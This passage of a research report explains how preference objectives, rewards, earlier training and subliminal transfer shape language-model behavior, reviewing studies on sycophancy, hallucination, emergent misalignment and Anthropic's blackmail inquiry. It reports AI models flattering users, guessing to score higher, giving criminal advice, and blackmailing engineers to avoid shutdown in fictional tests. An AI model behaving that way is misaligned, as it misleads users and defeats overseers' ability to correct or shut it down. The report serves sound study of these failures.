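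Reading the pairs one by one would miss some effects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studies preference pairs that look unrelated to sycophancy but make a model more sycophantic when it trains on them. Researchers select these pairs by measuring how much the instruction "You are extremely sycophantic" increases another model's preference for the accepted response, then keeping the pairs with the largest increases, so no single pair needs to contain flattery. The paper's method searches for a written instruction that describes the combined effect of training on the selected pairs, and it recovered instructions that reflected the hidden trait. However, the researchers selected pairs for one trait at a time in these tests, and an ordinary preference dataset may teach many traits at once.

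## When does the objective produce behavior that few or no training examples show?

OLMo 2 began complying with some harmful requests during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor accepted responses over rejected ones instead of imitating examples. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* why developers want more than imitation. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model that imitates people will repeat it about half the time. Developers want the model to know about the misconception without ever stating it as true.

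### What a preference pair teaches

For a prompt x with an accepted response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the same model gave it before this stage. The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

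Suppose β is 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the difference between their logarithms is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of both responses, the loss does not change, because a factor common to both ratios cancels out. If training doubles the probability of the accepted response and halves that of the rejected one, the difference is log 4, σ(log 4) is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

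A habit that is rare in the accepted responses can therefore become common in the model. Suppose one teacher model writes every accepted response and another writes every rejected one. A habit appears in 3 percent of the first teacher's responses and 1 percent of the second's, and the student starts out showing it in 12 percent of its own. A student that imitated the accepted responses perfectly would drop to 3 percent. A student that minimized the DPO loss perfectly would instead multiply its starting probability for each kind of response by the ratio of the first teacher's rate to the second's, raised to the power 1/β, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. With β at 1, that gives 0.12 × 3 = 0.36 for responses with the habit and 0.88 × (97/99) = 0.86 for the rest. After rescaling, the habit's share rises from 12 percent to 29 percent.

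### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Blank and colleagues found a case of this kind in August 2026. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." Across 1,000 questions and 11 such challenges, the model switched to a wrong answer 12.5 percent of the time before DPO and 31.6 percent of the time after it.

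The preference data contained no examples of this behavior. Only 4 percent of the roughly 260,000 pairs came from conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. In those 11, both responses did what the user asked, and the accepted one was simply better written. The researchers also used a judge model to score how far each response endorsed the user's view. Agreement was about equally rare in accepted responses (5.9 percent) and rejected ones (6.4 percent). When just one response in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, that response was accepted only 10.6 percent of the time, so on the surface the data discouraged agreeing with mistakes.

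The two teachers did differ, however, in how often they gave in to challenges. For about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6 percent of challenges and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6 percent. A student trained only on these pairs gave in to 38.1 percent, far more than either teacher. When Blank and colleagues kept Qwen3-32B as the source of accepted responses but took the rejected ones from Qwen3-14B, which gave in to 5.3 percent, the student's rate fell to 15.8 percent. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates.

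They then varied the objective, starting each time from the same model and using the same dataset:

| Training on the preference data | Gave in to challenges |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.5% |
| Imitation of accepted responses | 21.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% |
| KTO | 33.6% |
| SimPO | 39.2% |
| IPO | 42.4% |
| ORPO | 44.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% |

The last six are other objectives that, like DPO, use both good and bad responses. All of them increased sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, while imitation increased it less than half as much as DPO. The figures for IPO and APO-Down are less reliable because those two models often failed to give a readable answer to the challenge.

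As in the invented hospital example, both factors pass the retraining test. Replacing imitation with DPO on the same data raises the rate by 10 points, and changing the teachers under DPO can move it by more than 30 points. Neither factor explains the result alone, because the gap between the teachers affects the student only when the objective compares their responses. Imitation never uses the rejected responses, so replacing Qwen3-0.6B with any other model would not have changed a student trained that way.

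Reversing the labels, so that the small model's responses became the accepted ones, lowered the rate to 0.6 percent. This confirms that the direction of the comparison matters, but the model trained on the reversed labels changed in other ways too. Its accuracy on the full set of questions was 39.3 percent, compared with 57.7 percent with the original labels, partly because it became wordy and often ran out of space before answering. As with the swapped labels in OLMo 2, the size of the drop in the rate does not measure what the model learned from the original labels.

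Filtering the data barely helped. Besides the failed removal of 60,000 pairs, the researchers tried the instruction-based selection from the previous section, this time with an instruction to yield to social pressure. With OLMo 3's own settings, training on the top 25,000 pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on a random 25,000. Sycophancy depended instead on the number of pairs. Students trained on 10,000, 50,000 and 75,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models gave in 14.3, 27.3 and 31.1 percent of the time. Since 75,000 pairs are enough to reach the finished model's level, a developer could discard 70 percent of the dataset and still get the full effect.

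DPO does not always make models more sycophantic. In Tülu 3, another model with published training data, the official DPO stage lowered the rate from 11.4 to 7.0 percent. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu's prompts but had the two Qwen models write the responses, DPO raised it to 27.0 percent. The effect also depends on how the user objects. When the user proposed a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 switched to it about 97 percent of the time both before and after DPO, so that weakness must come from an earlier stage.

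### Rewards that reach further than intended

In reinforcement learning, a behavior can become more common without anyone supplying an example of it, because the model learns from its own responses. OpenAI has described two such cases in ChatGPT.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

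In an invented example, the main reward gives an honest response 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the honest response scores higher, 0.88 to 0.74. At 50 percent, the flattering response scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70. Training now favors flattery, although no rating has changed and neither reward has become less accurate.

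OpenAI called this an early assessment. The ratings may be only part of the cause, because the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new reward. The episode still shows how a developer can miss such a change. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it.

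The second case is better documented. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52 percent. OpenAI did not consider the increase alarming until these mentions became more frequent again with GPT-5.4.

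Its investigators first looked at where the word appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy," came with an instruction to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

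The instruction alone could explain some of this, so the investigators next examined the rewards. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it tended to score the responses with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked. Comparing responses to the same task rules out the explanation that tasks that invite mentions of goblins also happen to earn high rewards.

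This did not explain why goblins also appeared in other personalities, since OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instruction. The investigators tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without that instruction. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the instruction started lower. The same weights produce every personality, so a change that makes a word more likely in one setting can easily make it more likely in others.

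The habit then entered the training data. OpenAI reuses some of the responses that its models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The reward had made creatures more common in those responses, so some responses that mentioned creatures became fine-tuning examples, and training on them made the next model more likely to mention creatures. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further searching showed that the habit also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

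An auditor who saw only GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data would find examples full of goblins and reasonably blame them. The auditor would be right about that stage but would miss the earlier cause, which is the reward that produced the examples. If a developer deleted the examples but kept the reward, it would probably produce new ones.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

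The three pieces of evidence are consistent with one another, but they all come from observing a single series of models. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the reward. It also removed the reward and filtered the data together, so it is impossible to tell from later models how much each step contributed.

### False statements from true text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a pretrained language model would state falsehoods, such as invented birthdays or book titles, even if every sentence in its training data were true.

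They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a statement in E. They then use the model as a lie detector that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The test is a mixture, half of it true statements drawn from the same source as the training data and half of it errors picked at random. If err_iiv is the share of this test that the detector gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

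err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often they occur in real text.

The factor of 2 comes from the detector's two kinds of mistake. A random error that it wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. A true statement that it wrongly rejects has received too little probability from the model. If the model is calibrated, the total probability of all rejected statements is still correct, so the missing probability must have gone to other rejected statements, nearly all of which are false.

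Suppose real text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the training data are entirely correct but cover only 800 of them. Pairing each person with each of 365 dates gives 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A well-calibrated model gives each of the 800 known birthdays a probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other 200 people's 73,000 possible birthdays, because the data don't favor any date. Each of these gets slightly less than 1/364,000, so the detector rejects them all. It is therefore wrong about the 200 true ones, which make up 10 percent of the test. The bound is 2 × 0.1 − 1/364, or 19.7 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9 percent.

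A different model could avoid every error by giving each known birthday a probability of 1/800 and never mentioning anyone else. Its δ would be 0.2, so the bound would not rule it out. But the pretraining loss on a piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so this model would have an infinite loss on any new text containing one of the other 200 birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that when δ is not zero, the model could lower its expected loss by scaling its high probabilities up or down. Successful pretraining should therefore make δ small, and the bound then implies that the model will make errors.

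Nobody knows how many facts the training data leave out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates this from the share of facts that appear exactly once, a technique that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. By this estimate, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

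The "about" covers a good deal. For N training examples and facts with no pattern to them, the 2025 version guarantees, with 99 percent probability, an error rate of at least

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of facts that appear once and m is the number of wrong answers per question. With s at 20 percent, m at 364 and δ at zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only 8 percent. A hundred million guarantee 18 percent.

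The errors come from combining incomplete data with an objective that rewards a model for giving probability to whatever might be true. It is fair to blame the data in part, since adding the 200 missing birthdays would remove the errors in the example, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a perfect predictor trained on unlimited true text would make none. But no collection contains every fact. Correcting every false sentence would not help, because Kalai and colleagues already assume that the training data contain none. Adding examples of people saying "I don't know" would not remove the bound either, because the theorem holds even when such responses count as valid.

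### Exams that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because most tests of language models give no credit for that answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave none, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can never lower the score. Two models know the answers to 60 questions and have a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The model that admits ignorance scores 60, while the one that guesses averages 64 points and 36 false statements.

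Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and stating this rule in the question. A model then gains from answering only if its chance of being right exceeds t. If t is 75 percent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The honest model still scores 60, while the guesser's average falls to 64 − 36 × 3, or −44.

A benchmark is an objective in the sense used here only if a developer trains on its score, but it can act like one when developers use it to choose between candidate models or training methods. In a later version of the argument, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and decline whenever the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44 percent to 14 percent, but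 it also cut correct ones from 49 to 42 percent. A developer comparing accuracy alone would reject the safer method. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same method would raise the average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

Telling GPT-5 the scoring rule, without the double-checking, raised its score with that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18. So some of the guessing depends on which scoring rule the model assumes, and a developer can change that assumption without retraining. However, the researchers did not train any model under a different grading rule, so the claim that grading makes hallucination persist is plausible but untested.

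### Objections and current guessing rates

The theory does not easily explain invented references. Authors, libraries and journals mention a published work many times, so few references should appear only once, yet models have been notorious for making them up. Kalai and Vempala acknowledged this in 2023. The *Nature* version suggests that the network itself may be the cause, because it stores titles less reliably than a database would. The same paper gives miscounted letters as another error of this kind. Models process tokens rather than letters, and in the 2025 paper DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK." DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted one. These errors point to the architecture as a further cause, which neither better data nor fairer grading would fully address.

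Other researchers question how much the mathematics proves. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough, and that Kalai and Vempala needed an extra assumption about probabilities to avoid this. The 2025 version does not weaken as the data grow, but it assumes that all answers are random and unrelated to one another, which fits birthdays better than most of what people ask about.

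*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the more practical criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive not to abstain, but do not separate them by experiment. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs, so a difference in behavior would be easier to attribute to incentives.

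Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models can avoid it, because they can decline to answer. The two positions are compatible if the proof counts any response other than the correct answer, including "I don't know", as a hallucination.

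Recent measurements support the view that how often a model guesses depends only partly on how much it knows. AA-Omniscience, a test with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. When Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, introduced it, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to give the correct answer at maximum effort, it guessed 92 percent of the time. The rate for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was 51 percent at the same setting, with no loss of accuracy.

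According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the firm's leaderboard that month, at 1 percent. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67 percent of the questions correctly. A model evidently does not need broad knowledge to stop guessing. But these finished models differ in data, objective and size, so comparing them cannot show which of the three made GPT-6 Astra more likely to abstain when it lacked the answer.

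## How much does a model's earlier training decide what new data teach it?

A developer who fine-tunes a model starts from weights that earlier data have already shaped. OLMo 3, for example, seems to have had several of its habits before it was trained on the fine-tuning examples that might have produced them. This report counts the starting weights as part of the new run's training procedure, because they are neither its examples nor its objective. But they carry the effects of earlier training, so two models with different earlier training can learn different things from the same examples.

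### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the models gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 preregistered questions.

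When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, the broad misbehavior largely disappeared, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not cause it either. The models seem to have learned less from the code itself than from the kind of assistant that would provide insecure code without a warning.

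*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect well beyond code. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned each time it was fine-tuned on wrong answers in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct answers in the same fields had no such effect. In an example from OpenAI's shorter account, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance responded to a request for quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank.

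### Personas from pretraining

Wang and colleagues attribute the broad effects of fine-tuning on bad advice to what the model learned in pretraining. Internet text quotes experts, liars and villains, and a model that predicts such text has to learn how each of them talks. Fine-tuning could then strengthen a villainous persona that the model already had, which would affect its answers on every subject.

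To test this, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's pretraining data to find features the model had probably formed before post-training. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after the bad fine-tuning. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's representations to see whether it caused misbehavior. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal and a scheming character in fan fiction. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them give fewer.

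When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that the training drew on something the model could already represent.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead explains the misalignment as the erosion of earlier safety training by narrow fine-tuning. This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In reinforcement learning, however, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it, so safety training may give some protection there.

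Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any bad fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in the model's representations. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model made as many as 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

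This is good evidence that the misbehavior relies on something the model already had, but weaker evidence that the model got it from pretraining, because the model had already been through post-training. Blocking the directions also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, which may be how it prevented the broad misbehavior. The original control result also did not replicate in this model. In Nadaf's own runs, educational code led to misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for insecure code.

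*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the kind of pretraining text that such personas might come from. The researchers identified features that cause misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated those features most. Many were about villains, domination and coercion. But fine-tuning on the documents they found did not reliably cause misalignment, even after they cleaned up the text and paired each document with a suitable prompt.

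GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training Gemma 3 on these made 10.4 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with 4.0 percent for questions and answers inspired by random documents. Both the subject of the text and its form therefore mattered.

It is unclear whether a language model's phrasing is part of what makes the form effective, but human writing can also cause broad misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on people's answers from a chemistry forum, and the models became broadly misaligned. Downvoted answers had the larger effect, but top-rated ones also had some. Erosion of safety training might explain the effect of good chemistry answers, which a villainous persona does not easily explain.

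### How well the starting model predicts the outcome

Zhang and colleagues found that the better a model had learned the bad examples, as measured by its training loss, the more misaligned its other answers usually became. They tried several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would teach the examples with less effect on other answers. On the largest sets of test questions, the choice of schedule made a difference of only about 4 points out of 100. One dataset may therefore look more harmful than another just because a developer trained on it more intensively.

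Across questions, each fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores had a correlation of about 0.3 with those of the pretrained model it came from, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for roughly 9 percent of the variation. Representations of the questions from before the bad fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of it. Different bad datasets spoiled the model's answers to the same questions by different amounts, so the earlier model did not determine everything.

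The format of the new data also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote several datasets in a different format without changing their content. In one dataset of chats, the assistant expresses unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, it writes short programs that return the same sentences. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent.

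Li and colleagues explain this by how far each test question was from the training prompts in the starting model's representations. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one question, because the researchers averaged groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

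They consider this evidence against the persona explanation. If bad data switched on a general evil persona, it should affect a model much as telling it to be evil does. But in models told to be evil, harm had no consistent relation to distance. They also took the internal direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, whereas removing the medical model's own direction lowered them to 1.3 percent.

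These results count against the idea that all misaligned models share a single villainous persona. They are compatible with there being several personas, which different data strengthen to different degrees. Wang and colleagues had already identified ten features that affected misalignment.

Further training may also repair a model less fully on prompts that resemble the bad training data. OpenAI reported that training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to bring the insecure-code model's measured misalignment back to zero. But Dubiński and colleagues found that later training on harmless data can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the bad examples (recounted in *Knowingly Wrong*, 2026).

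None of these experiments varied the pretraining data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) did, in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using a small model and an artificial language. Each task had two possible answers, one of which they labeled misaligned. They varied how often that answer appeared in pretraining, then fine-tuned the model to give it on one task in one subject area. On the hardest task, the misaligned answer spread to other subjects about 7 percent of the time when it made up 32.5 percent of the pretraining examples, and 15 percent of the time when it made up all of them. On the easiest task, the figure stayed between 15 and 18 percent. Earlier data thus changed what the new data taught, but mainly on tasks the model had not learned well.

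### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Some harmless-looking data can affect a model substantially, whereas the villain documents had little effect despite their alarming subject. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls, an effect they called subliminal learning. Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

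A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates how this can happen. Its output is *a* + *b* when it continues a list of numbers, and *b* when someone asks about owls. Both weights start at 0. Giving the teacher a liking for owls raises its *b* to 1, which also raises its output on numbers to 1. A student with the same starting weights then trains only on numbers, with the loss

(*a* + *b* − 1)².

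The slope is the same for both weights, so they rise together until each reaches 0.5. The student thus picks up half of the teacher's preference for owls without training on any questions about them. If a different model's output on numbers were *a* + *c*, the same training would leave its *b* at 0.

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher if both started with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's representations. Removing this direction while the teacher wrote its data eliminated nearly all transfer of the teacher's trait to the student. Adding it to a model with no instruction about the trait was enough to cause transfer.

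Skills can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was 97.6 percent accurate at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student based on the same model as the teacher by 16.8 points, from about 27 percent. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, reached 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control.

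Results like this led some researchers to conclude that teacher and student must share their starting weights, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues. In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that they don't have to. They trained many small Pythia language models on number sequences from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and measured how much more likely each student became to name that animal than a matched control:

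| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different models is therefore real but usually weak, and some of the strongest cases came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. The initial weights in the second row are random numbers drawn before the model has read anything. In these models, they still influenced what a student could learn from lists of numbers after pretraining was complete. In a second family of models, OLMo, sharing only the initial weights did not increase transfer.

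Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities for it. Students from the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage, but the amount of pretraining mattered a lot. Students taken from 2,000 steps into pretraining learned almost nothing from fully trained teachers, but teachers from the same early point could pass a preference to later students. The ability to pick up a trait this way evidently develops during pretraining, and later than the ability to pass it on.

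### Separating the teacher from the text

When a teacher writes all of the student's data, researchers cannot vary the teacher and the data independently. Askin and colleagues avoided this problem with distillation, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token in a text. The teacher does not need to have written that text.

One experiment distilled misaligned teachers based on Llama-3.1-8B into students that initially gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time. The rate rose to 71.5 percent when the distillation text was the teachers' answers to a broad range of requests, filtered to remove misaligned content. It rose to only 28.0 percent with the teachers' answers to mathematics problems, even though there were about six times as many examples, and to 21.8 percent with the correct published solutions to those problems. Those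 solutions contain nothing harmful, so the increase they produced must have come from the teachers' probabilities.

A second experiment, with Qwen3-14B, used two misaligned models that had learned bad behavior on different tasks. Either could supply the probabilities, and either could write the text. These are the shares of the student's answers that were misaligned on four kinds of request:

| Teacher's bad training | Writer's bad training | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
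|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

Changing the writer made little difference, while changing the teacher changed the whole pattern. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears and the data control how much of it transfers. But in this table, changing the teacher also lowered the average amount, from about 52 percent to between 13 and 16 percent.

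Misalignment also passed to students when they wrote the text themselves and the teacher only scored it. Removing misaligned responses before each update did not reduce the transfer. Under the definitions used here, a teacher's probabilities for a fixed text are labels, so they count as training data. A teacher that scores the student's own writing acts like a reward model, so it counts as part of the objective. Searching the text would miss the cause under both methods.

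### Anthropic's blackmail inquiry

Researchers who build a misaligned teacher know where its misbehavior came from. A company that finds misbehavior in its own product has to work backward. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Its own Claude 4 was among them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

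- Training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behavior.
- Claude had generalized badly from other parts of its training, such as training for capabilities.
- Safety training had not covered situations like this, so Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining.

They now think the third explanation is largely right. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, but in the test the model acted on its own and had access to email. Pretraining text includes many science-fiction stories about AIs that turn on people. On this account, the model treated the test as the opening of such a story and continued it.

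Several findings fit this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the safety training applied mainly to the Claude character. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Misbehavior also declined during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model without the new training, which Kutasov and colleagues regard as evidence against the first two explanations.

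Demonstrating good behavior helped only a little. Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior on three tests fell from 22 to 15 percent after training on about 10,000 responses in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A dataset a tenth of the size, in which users faced a dilemma and the assistant advised them, worked at least as well. In an experiment with a different setup, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, combined with stories about good AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

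But as with the swapped labels in OLMo 2, a successful fix does not prove what caused the problem. Even if a badly designed reward had taught Claude 4 to blackmail people, training on well-reasoned refusals could have reduced the behavior, so the fall to 3 percent fits all three explanations. Some fixes also work only in situations that resemble the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

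The effect of the name and the decline during reinforcement learning are better evidence, because some of the three explanations predict them better than others. But the reinforcement-learning experiment used a smaller model and only harmlessness exercises, so it provides little evidence about whether training for other skills contributed. A more direct test would be to repeat Claude 4's original training without the suspected rewards, or to pretrain a model without the stories.

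### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of the second test. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced most AI-related documents with other text. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

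Each test question described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one group of questions but not those in the other. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
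| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The experiment supports a premise of Anthropic's explanation, that training text about AI affects how a model acts as an AI assistant. It does not show that ordinary web text makes a model favor misaligned actions, because the ordinary model still chose the aligned action slightly more often than the 50 percent expected by chance. Adding bad examples only lowered that rate to about 50 percent. The filter also removed neutral and favorable writing about AI, so the improvement from filtering can't be attributed to removing science fiction alone.

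Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about good AIs. Even the model trained on extra accounts of bad AIs was less misaligned than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early training on accounts of bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. They pretrained each model only once, so chance could also have contributed.

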